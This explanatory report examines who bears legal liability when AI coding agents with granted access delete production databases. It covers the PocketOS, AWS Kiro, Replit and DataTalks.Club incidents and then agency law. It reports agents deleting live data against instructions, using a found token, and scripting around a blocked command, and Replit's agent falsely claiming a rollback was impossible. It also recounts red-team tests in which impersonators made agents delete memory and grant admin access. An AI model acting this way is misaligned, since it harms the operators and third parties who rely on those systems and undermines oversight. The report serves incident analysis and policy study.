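# Who is responsible when a permitted AI agent damages shared infrastructure

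## Agents, permissions and the parties who can prevent damage

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans a series of steps and carries them out through tools, such as a command line or the control interface of a cloud service. Programmers use agents to find faults in code, change database settings, install packages and deploy new versions of a service. Agents need access to real systems for this work, and some that were given it have deleted data or interrupted services that other people relied on. Deciding who must pay for such damage is harder than after an ordinary computer intrusion, because the agent had some kind of permission and several organisations contributed to what it did.

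| Party | Who that is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The organisation that trains the AI model on which an agent runs | OpenAI, which trains the GPT models |
| Tool vendor | The company that turns a model into an agent product, or supplies the tools through which the agent acts | Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code |
| Operator | The person or organisation that sets an agent to work and gives it access | A programmer, or the programmer's employer |
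| Infrastructure host | The company that runs the cloud, database or code-hosting service on which the agent acts | Railway or DigitalOcean, which rent out servers and databases |
| Repository maintainer | A person who decides what enters a shared code repository, often an unpaid volunteer | The volunteer in charge of an open-source library |
| Third party | Someone who suffers harm and has no contract with the party they want to hold responsible | A shop that uses the operator's software and wants to claim against the operator's host |

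One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each train models and sell agents that run on them. The names of the roles also vary between texts. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for a company that adapts a model to a particular use, here the tool vendor. In the European Union's AI Act, the deployer is whoever uses the system "under its authority", here the operator. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses the Act's definition.

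### From a request to a deleted database

For example, a company that sells booking software to shops might run two copies of its service, a live one called production and a test environment for trying out changes. The login page in the test environment stops working, and a programmer sends an agent a one-line request to find and fix the fault.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, describes how an agent handles a request. The agent product sends the model the request, a description of the current situation and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which may include an instruction to use one of those tools, but it does not run the tools itself. The product runs the instruction or declines to, then sends the result back to the model, and the loop repeats. Burgess stresses that the receiving side of each exchange can refuse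 what arrives, so somebody could have installed a check at every hand-over.

Suppose that after a few failed repairs the model returns a command to delete the test database's storage volume and build a new one. The model developer influences how often this happens, through training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they ran into edits that a user had made in the meantime. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user repeatedly make conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. The system card also warns that an innocent request such as "clean the folder" can hide a command that permanently erases work.

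Training of this kind makes destructive actions less likely but does not rule them out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. Two months earlier, OpenAI had looked into reports that GPT-5.6 was deleting users' files. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes an explanation from OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that the model tried to redefine the setting that points to the user's home folder, and then deleted the folder by mistake. Most of these deletions happened where users had given the agent full access and switched off the protections around it, so the damage depended on users' settings as well as the model's error.

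Those settings belong to the tool vendor and the operator. The vendor can make the product hold a risky command and show a confirmation prompt, and the operator can read the prompt and refuse. The protection depends on how carefully the operator reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment. A research vendor gave coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

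These numbers probably make human review look worse than it is. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace prompts with the automated check. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed working practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Even so, 20.6% said they approve by default, and the true share may be higher because people rarely overstate their own carelessness. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

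Suppose the programmer clicks "yes". To take effect on the host's systems, the command still needs a credential, a secret string (usually a token) that identifies an account to the host. The host decides what kinds of credential exist, and the operator decides which of them the agent can reach. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a Railway customer can create a token for the whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and even a single environment inside it. DigitalOcean's *database:delete* reference page shows permissions divided by action instead of by place, so a token can delete a managed database only if it carries a scope for exactly that. If the agent in the example holds a token for the test environment alone, a deletion aimed at production fails even if the programmer approved it. With a token for the whole account, only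 an identifier in the command determines whether it deletes the test database or the live one, and a model can get that identifier wrong.

The command then reaches the host. Abdelwahab describes the traditional arrangement, in which the customer's software authenticates and requests an operation, and the host runs it. Automated scripts have long relied on this arrangement, and the host treats an agent's command the same way. The host's main precaution is delayed deletion. Railway now keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours so that the customer can restore it, even if every earlier check has failed. Delayed deletion is less help against interruptions, because the service stays down until someone notices and restores the data.

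The agent might have repaired the fault by changing code instead. It would then usually open a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into a shared repository, which the repository maintainer can read and reject. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises operators to treat an agent's suggestions like any other pull request, by running tests and reviewing each diff. Hosts can make this review harder to skip. Salerno and colleagues note that GitHub's coding agent can push changes to its own branch but not directly to the default branch, the main line of the code.

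Each party's knowledge limits what it can do. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know how their models typically fail but not how people will use them, while users know the use but may not know the failures. At the booking company, only the programmer could know that a file on the same machine contained a token for the live database. But a programmer has no control over some behaviour. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model reproducing sensitive training data, which a developer can curb more reliably in the model than each downstream company could with its own safeguards.

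### Three layers of permission

The programmer "allowed" the agent to act in three separate senses, and much of the later legal argument turns on keeping them apart.

Access covers the files and networks the agent can reach, and whatever its credentials open. Approval settings determine which actions wait for a human decision. Teaching slides from UT Austin summarize these two layers as "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Written instructions are the third layer. They include the request itself and standing text from the vendor, the employer or a repository maintainer that the agent reads at the start of every task. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces a typical example of this standing text. It permits local, reversible actions such as editing files, and requires confirmation before the agent drops database tables, overwrites others' published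 work or modifies shared infrastructure.

The layers differ most in what enforces them. A host rejects a command whose token lacks the right scope. The operating system can confine an agent to a sandbox, which prevents it from writing outside a set area. OpenAI's coding agent runs in one by default, with network access off and changes limited to the working folder. The agent product enforces the approval settings. Nothing outside the model enforces a written instruction. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, instructions "shape what Claude tries to do" but do not change what the product allows.

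The risk of an approval setting also depends on what the agent can access. An agent that never asks for approval can't damage a database if it can only read files, but if it has a token for the live system, nothing checks its actions before they reach the host. Access can even let an agent change its own approval settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a shared computing service for scientists whose agents may edit a user's project files freely but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder. The designers chose this rule because the agent's permission settings are in that folder, so an agent that could write there without asking could widen its own permissions.

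The layers often conflict. In the simplest case, an agent is told not to touch production but holds a token that gives it access. Approval rules can mislead more subtly, because some match a command's wording rather than its effect. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, does not catch the same command with an option between the two words. An operator may therefore believe that the agent cannot push code when it still can.

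Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe a case in which the layers never openly clashed but the exposure was still serious. Three developers on one team had switched off their agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials that gave access to production databases. During routine debugging, two of the agents ran commands that deleted production tables. No data was lost, because the developers had just created the tables as temporary ones and planned to rebuild them. But nothing in the setup distinguished temporary tables from customer records. Salomon and colleagues distinguish an agent's mandate, which is the task people gave it, from its effective authority, which is what it can actually cause. Their account is anonymised, rests on confidential records, and does not show how common such setups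 are. Anthropic's usage figures give some idea, since 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off, though many of those may run in isolated environments where little can go wrong.

Which layer a court should treat as the real permission is a question of law that these technical facts leave open.

### Why the damage reaches people who never agreed

Shared infrastructure means systems that several parties depend on, such as cloud services, production databases, code repositories and package registries (the public stores from which programmers download ready-made components). If an agent damages a file on the programmer's own laptop, the loss falls on someone who chose to use the agent, but if it deletes the booking company's live database, hundreds of shops lose their appointments. Car-rental businesses that relied on the software company PocketOS were in a similar position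 in April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. A faulty change to a popular open-source library can spread further, into the products of companies that have never heard of the operator.

Reed and colleagues call such a person the recipient, who experiences the agent's action without having any part in it. The shops could not narrow the token's permissions or refuse the prompt, and most would not have known that their supplier used an agent. They can limit the loss by keeping their own copies of their bookings, but they cannot prevent the deletion.

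### Basic legal terms

A contract binds the people who made it. The booking company has separate contracts with its host, its tool vendor and each shop, and each contract can settle in advance who bears which loss. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) cites Treude's analysis of fourteen policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, which found that vendors consistently placed responsibility for correctness and later consequences on the user. Such a term governs a dispute between the vendor and the booking company, but it does not bind a shop that never signed it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), contract does not allocate loss "to the person harmed".

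A shop with no contract to rely on may be able to claim in negligence or strict liability. In negligence, it would have to show that the host, for example, owed it a duty of care, did less than a reasonable host would have done, and so caused the loss. Strict liability does not depend on a lack of care, but the claimant must typically still prove that a product was defective. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components.

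Courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. This matters wherever the main harm is an interrupted service. For example, a shop that cannot take bookings for two days loses sales even though none of its property is damaged.

The remaining terms apply when several parties are at fault. Suppose the shops lose $90,000 and a court finds the booking company two-thirds responsible and its host one-third. Under joint and several liability, the shops may recover the whole $90,000 from either. If they collect it from the host, the host can recover $60,000 from the booking company through a claim for contribution. If the booking company is bankrupt, the host bears the whole $90,000, whereas under a rule of separate shares the shops would go without the $60,000. An indemnity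 is a contractual promise to cover another party's loss or liability. If the booking company had given the host one that covered this event, the host could claim all $90,000 from it, regardless of the court's percentages.

Legal liability, an obligation that a court will enforce, is narrower than moral blame. Reed and colleagues describe moral responsibility as spread over a chain of actors who may be hard to identify, whereas legal responsibility for a human agent's acts or a machine's failure depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took against them. A programmer who approved the deletion without reading it may deserve blame without owing the shops any money. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may owe a large sum even if it did everything a careful firm would do.

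Repair is a separate matter, and usually the most urgent. Whoever holds the backups can restore the data, whether or not they were at fault. Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered a customer's database after an agent deleted it through Railway's interface. The recovery reduced the loss anyone could claim for, but it did not determine who should bear the cost of the hours before the data was restored.

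## Incidents in which agents used access they had been given

PocketOS, the Railway customer that got its database back, is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its case is one of four between July 2025 and April 2026 that the people involved have described in enough detail to reconstruct. In each, an agent deleted live systems or data using access that somebody had given it or left within its reach.

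### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging (test) environment. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for the token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. A single command with this token deleted the production database. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds and that Railway's interface required no confirmation.

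Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and PocketOS had not given it to the agent. He writes that he would never have stored it had he known it could also delete volumes. According to Crane, every Railway token effectively has full permissions, and customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, says the right scope existed but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

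Both may be partly right. Railway limits its narrower tokens by where they apply, and Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf. So even the narrowest token available for managing the live service's domains could apparently still have let the agent delete the live service's database.

It is less clear which instruction the agent broke. Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply, which lists several rules and says the agent violated all of them. The most specific rule prohibits destructive git commands (git is the tool programmers use to track versions of their code) unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume through Railway's interface is not a git command, but the rule's purpose plainly covers it, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The reply is also weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a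 model composes such an explanation afterward and it need not match whatever produced the command.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so PocketOS lost access to them along with the data. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. By 27 April it had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

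Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reads him as blaming Railway's design more than the agent. He criticized Cursor for advertising guardrails against destructive commands. He also cited a case from December 2025 in which Cursor's agent kept running commands after a user told it to run nothing, and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. Crane does not describe PocketOS's own approval settings, so Cursor may have failed to hold a command for approval, or PocketOS may have allowed the agent to run commands without asking.

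Railway accepted part of the blame. Abdelwahab admitted that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored.

The rental firms and PocketOS bore the cost of the emergency work, and Railway carried out the recovery. Crane had contacted lawyers before he published his post. Once he had the data back, he wrote that he wanted to work with Railway to improve its tools.

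Railway announced the main change in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. Customers already had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, and Railway extended this delay to deletions made through its API, which the agent had used. It now delays the deletion of backups as well. Railway presents the extension as a response to the agent, but another customer had lost a database through the same gap eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported on Railway's support forum having deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the API, and did not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway's staff therefore knew about the difference, and the delay would also have protected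 customers who made the mistake by hand.

### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

In December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, went down after engineers used Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon develops and sells. Amazon was the operator, tool vendor and infrastructure host. The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon published a rebuttal a day later. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) describe the newspaper's account. The right-hand column below combines Amazon's rebuttal with its spokespeople's comments to the press.

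| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: an engineer had a misconfigured role with broader permissions than expected |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A "brief" interruption to one service in one region, with no customer inquiries |
| Checks | Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, and no second person had to approve the change | Kiro requests authorisation by default, and users configure which actions it can take |
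| Other incidents | A second outage, involving another Amazon agent | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

A role here is a set of permissions that an engineer takes on to do a job. The misconfigured role explains why the deletion succeeded, and Kiro's reported choice explains why it was attempted, so both accounts of the cause can be true. In its statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro made this choice. It argues that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or by hand. That is fair as far as the permissions go, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer working by hand would have deleted a live environment to change it.

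Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. But reviewers can catch both engineers' and agents' mistakes, so the rule does not show whether the engineer or the agent was at fault. It does suggest that Amazon no longer considered one person's judgement enough. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covered production access for agents.

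Amazon had a commercial reason to blame the permissions, because it sells subscriptions to Kiro and, Engadget reports, its management wanted 80% of a targeted group of employees to use the tool every week. Employees who resented that goal would have had a reason to blame the tool.

The harm was small by either account. The incident affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, while computing, storage and databases kept running. The Standard, which carried a Reuters report, places the affected region in mainland China. Neither side mentions a broken instruction, lost customer data or any payment to customers.

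### Replit

Replit likewise supplied both the agent and the database, but here the operator was an outside customer. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's agent by building an application with plain-language requests. Fortune reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

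The agent was working in the development environment, but it could also access the production database because Replit did not yet automatically separate development from production. SaaStr adds that Replit had no planning-only mode, so the agent could still change live code while users discussed a plan with it. The freeze therefore seems to have existed only as a written instruction.

The agent made a second error when it wrongly reported that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself, but an operator who believed the agent could have abandoned data that was still there. According to The Stack (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. TechTarget quotes him explaining that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. Lemkin told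 Fortune that he would have challenged the claim if he had known then what he had since learned.

Lemkin asked publicly how anyone could use such a tool in production. Masad accepted the blame on Replit's behalf and called the deletion "unacceptable". SFist (2025) reports that he also offered Lemkin a refund, which would not cover the time Lemkin spent on the recovery. Replit began to separate development databases from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, started work on a planning-only mode and gave the agent better documentation. The separation does the most to prevent the original error, because an agent confined to a development database cannot delete live data even if it ignores an instruction.

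### DataTalks.Club

In February 2026, an agent deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, blames himself. He published his account as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and added details in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

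On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. He managed his systems with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description and records what it has created in a state file. The agent recommended a separate Terraform setup for the new site, but Grigorev put both sites in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also switched off the agent's permission prompts.

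Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to build everything again. Grigorev expected five or six new resources, saw about a hundred, and stopped the process. He then told the agent to delete the duplicates. He recalled to Rootly that he also told it not to touch production and to show him a list first.

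While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from the old computer. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked this folder and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, because this would be simpler than removing the duplicates individually. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. The command deleted the platform's network, servers and database, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

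The result violated his instruction to leave production alone. But he had seen the command that caused it and agreed to it, so a confirmation prompt might not have helped. He would have had to check what the state file contained at that moment to catch the error.

AWS had deleted the automatic backups along with the database, as requested. Grigorev could not open a technical support ticket on his existing plan, so he paid for an upgrade that added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support staff found a backup that he could not see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. His students went without the platform for a day.

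He now reads every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself. He moved the state file to shared storage, gave the new site its own Terraform setup, and switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He also keeps backups that would survive the deletion of the database, and a nightly test restores one of them. But he left development and production in the same AWS account, because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person. In the interview he argued that blocking particular commands is a weak defence, citing a post he had seen about an agent that reportedly got around a blocked deletion command by writing a script to do the same thing. He argued more broadly that an agent should have no way to reach production at all.

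PocketOS, Lemkin and Grigorev all recovered their data because the host still had a usable copy. None of them could count on it at the time, because two could not see the copy and an agent had told the other that a rollback was impossible.

### Tests with real tools and accounts

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what can happen when people try to mislead agents, which nobody did in these four incidents. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with unrestricted command-line access and, in some cases, administrator rights. The agents also had email accounts and could talk to people and each other on the chat service Discord. Every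 agent had an owner with authority over it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to find weaknesses in the agents, often interacting with them as strangers with no authority.

In one test, a researcher who did not own the agent, called Ash, emailed it a fictional password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message. After the researcher confirmed the request more than once, Ash wiped its entire local email setup, which the owner then had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website. The agent in the Replit incident also described data as gone for good when a copy still existed.

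Another researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the change in the channel where the two had been talking, because the account ID was still the same. In a new private channel, however, Ash accepted the false name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the researcher administrative access.

Agents also used up their owners' resources without deleting anything. A stranger brought down one owner's email server by sending about ten emails with 10-megabyte attachments. When a researcher asked the agent Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs that were not set to stop and reported that the setup was complete. Two agents told to keep answering each other did so for at least nine days.

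The agents resisted some attempts to manipulate them. One researcher tried to persuade an agent called Jarvis to change a bank account number in a stored email. Jarvis could have edited the message because it shared storage with the email server, but it refused despite several arguments. In another test, an agent rejected more than fourteen variations on messages with fake administrator tags.

Shapira and colleagues count at least ten significant security breaches. They say they set out to show that such failures exist, and they did not document every failed attempt, so the count cannot be used as a failure rate. Their agents also had unusually loose settings. They could use tools without restriction and rewrite their own instructions. A company that restricted its agents more tightly would prevent some of these breaches.

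The study does add a party that the four incidents lack, a stranger who asks for the damage. For the deleted email setup, Shapira and colleagues list several candidates for fault:

- the stranger who made the request
- the agent that carried it out
- the owner who did not configure access controls
- the developers of the framework, who gave the agent unrestricted use of the command line
- the company that trained the model

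They leave the choice between them open.

### How much the public record covers

Public cases are a poor guide to how often agents damage shared infrastructure. The PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club incidents became known because the operators wrote about their losses, and the Cost Explorer interruption because employees talked to a newspaper. The Stack observes that AWS publishes a full account of only about one incident a year. Salomon and colleagues' case of the deleted production tables was published only in anonymised form. Crane lists several earlier deletions by Cursor's agent, but he collected them to support a complaint and had no method for finding or checking cases. The 1,901 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?* concern AI in general, so they do not give a rate for agents either.

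All the agents described so far used access that people had given them or left open. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing left their permitted environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Unused precautions

The table lists steps that could have prevented each deletion or reduced the loss. The party took some of these steps only afterwards, and others follow from how the incident unfolded. In every incident, the model developer could have trained the model more strongly to ask before deleting anything, so the table has no column for developers. The accounts don't show how much that would have helped.

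| Incident | Operator | Tool vendor | Infrastructure host |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | PocketOS: keep the token where the agent could not read it; keep a recent backup outside Railway | Cursor: hold the deletion until a person approved it (PocketOS's approval settings are unknown) | Railway: delay deletions on every route; make each token's powers clear; store backups away from the data |
| Cost Explorer | Amazon: give the engineer a narrower role; require a second person's approval | Amazon: give Kiro fewer permissions than the engineer | Amazon: no separate step identified |
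| Replit | Lemkin: no step identified, since Replit had no planning-only mode | Replit: offer a planning-only mode; give the agent accurate documentation on recovery | Replit: separate development and production databases |
| DataTalks.Club | Grigorev: use separate Terraform setups; check the state file; switch on deletion protection; keep independent backups | Anthropic: keep a check on destructive commands even when the user switches off prompts | AWS: switch on deletion protection by default; show customers the backup it still holds |

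## What a permission authorises in law

An agent's access can allow a deletion that nobody authorised. Courts faced similar disputes long before software agents existed, when employees and other representatives used their powers in ways nobody had asked for.

### Rules for people who act for others

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The rules for deals the agent makes differ from the rules for injuries the agent causes.

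A human agent who makes a deal binds the principal if the agent had authority to make it. Actual authority covers whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. If a company asks its office manager to keep the office running, the manager has implied actual authority to order paper but not to sell the furniture. Apparent authority covers whatever an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, based on the principal's conduct. If the company presents the manager to suppliers as its buyer but privately forbids orders above $1,000, a supplier who does not know about the limit can usually hold the company to a $5,000 order.

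Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a software agent that went beyond what it was asked to do. Sebastian Heyneman asked it to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. A human assistant would have had no actual authority to agree to this. To hold Heyneman to the deal, the other side would have needed to show that he himself had made the assistant appear entitled to commit him to such a sum, and letting an assistant write to strangers is weak evidence of that. Heyneman said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

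For injuries, the main issue is whether the employee caused the harm within the scope of employment. If so, the employer is vicariously liable, meaning liable without any fault of its own, for the employee's negligence or other civil wrong. If a delivery driver leaves the route for a few minutes to buy lunch and hits a cyclist, a court will probably call this a detour and hold the employer liable. If the driver takes the van to another city for a weekend with friends, the trip is a frolic, and the employer is not vicariously liable for harm the driver causes on it. A prohibition does not by itself take an act outside the scope of employment, so a driver who speeds during a delivery against orders is still acting within it.

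A client who specifies only the result, and leaves an independent contractor to choose how to achieve it, is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Whether a worker is a contractor or an employee depends on who controls the manner and means of the work. In American law, a right to control counts even if the employer never uses it. Clients are still liable for their own carelessness, such as hiring a contractor they should have known was incompetent.

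### Where the analogy fails

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition of agency from the Restatement, an influential summary of the law. The definition requires two persons who both agree to the relationship. Software is not a legal person and cannot agree to anything, so an operator and its AI agent are not principal and agent in the legal sense.

Whether software can commit a legal wrong matters most for vicarious liability, which makes one party responsible for another's wrong. If software cannot commit one, the operator has nothing to be vicariously liable for. A court could extend the doctrine and treat the agent's acts as an employee's. Otherwise the victim must prove that the operator was careless or that a product was defective. The frolic rule, under which an employer is not liable for what an employee does after leaving the job for their own purposes,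 is also harsher on victims when applied to software. A cyclist injured by an employee who was driving on a frolic can still sue the driver. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so a finding that it left its job could leave the victim without a defendant.

Several of the tests also depend on what the human agent believed or wanted. An employee on a frolic, for example, is pursuing a purpose of their own. An AI agent that deletes a database to repair a login page may have decided badly, but it has no such purpose. A court could avoid guessing at the model's beliefs by asking what a competent person would have understood from the same instructions.

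Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong when people delegate. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify whether every platform is acceptable, when the agent must ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Human agents raise the same issues, and courts have developed principles for filling such gaps over centuries of case law. Principals also control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt warns that these may fail with software that acts at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret. He therefore argues that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure as well as existing doctrine.

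### Yao's test for a harmful step

Yao argues that the doctrines can still sort cases, again without claiming that AI systems are legal agents. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains joint action through plans that fit together. Each person's plan includes the other's part, and each adjusts to what the other does. AI agents imitate this behaviour well enough that users trust them and supervise them less. Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to find where its actions departed from the plan the user had endorsed.

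The framework has three types of interaction, one of which has two versions.

| Interaction | Who plans | Doctrine | Who tends to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person controls each step | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaborative planning: the agent carries out the work | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, for failing to limit risky steps; the user, for steps they controlled or knowingly approved |
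| Collaborative planning: the person carries out the work | The agent recommends and the person acts | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The person, for skipping checks; the developer, if the product hid its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues a goal nobody gave it | Frolic and detour, followed by strict product liability | The developer |

To place a harmful step in the table, a court would ask four questions:

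1. Does the log contain a goal set by a human?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as ordinary means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

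Suppose the booking company's agent deletes the live database while trying to repair the login page. The deletion was a misguided means to a goal the programmer set, so the control test applies even though nobody wanted the deletion. If the agent had instead deleted the data to make room for a project of its own, the deletion could not be traced to the login repair, and the case would count as drift. A high-risk step stays in the same category but creates a duty to obtain confirmation first, which Yao expects the product to enforce.

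Yao applies the test to each step separately because an incident can change type partway through. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack after its code contribution was rejected. The operator had given the agent broad freedom to find bugs, propose changes and blog. Yao classes that delegation as collaborative planning, and writing the attack as a shift towards drift. Publishing the attack raises the issue of confirmation again, because the operator had allowed blogging but had not reviewed the post.

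The outcome depends mostly on the second question, which is easy to answer yes when the goal is broad. Nearly any change to a server can pass as a means of "keeping the service running". The agents in the four incidents all appear to have been working on tasks that people had given them, so drift may be rare in infrastructure cases, and the outcome will usually depend on the control test. The third question treats permission as one thing, but a token can allow what a written instruction forbids, and Yao does not explain which should prevail. The framework mostly divides liability between users on one side and developers and deployers on the other. Yao says little about how to divide it between a model developer and a tool vendor, and gives the infrastructure host no role. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against the outcomes of real cases.

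### Whether loose supervision should protect the operator

An operator who sets an agent only a goal is like a contractor's client. Yao concludes that liability for the agent's dangerous steps should fall on the company that built it able to take them without limits, much as if the company had given a contractor dangerous tools. The operator should not automatically be liable for those steps.

The control test could reward carelessness. One company might write a detailed procedure for its agent and review every command, while another writes "fix the login page" and switches off the approval prompts. If both agents delete a live database, then on a simple reading of the test, the first company looks like an employer and the second like a client. The careful company is therefore more exposed to liability, and its lawyers might advise it to supervise less.

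According to Yao, users who knowingly put an agent into autonomous mode make a logged choice that may increase their share of the fault or support a defence that they accepted the risk. Yao does not treat the vendor as fully released, because permission to send replies without asking, for instance, does not cover inventing defamatory claims about a third party. That defence reduces what the user can recover from the vendor, but it does not help the shops, which accepted no risk and need their own claim against the booking company.

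If responsibility depends on what an operator "knowingly" granted, an operator who never checked what a token could do might be held less responsible than one who read the documentation. Ordinary negligence law avoids this result because its test is what a reasonable operator would have found out.

Contractor law also protects operators less than Yao's analogy suggests. An operator can usually narrow the agent's access, require approval or stop it mid-task, which looks like a right to control the work even if the operator never uses it. Contractors typically bring their own tools and can be sued for their mistakes, whereas an AI agent acts with its operator's credentials and cannot be sued.

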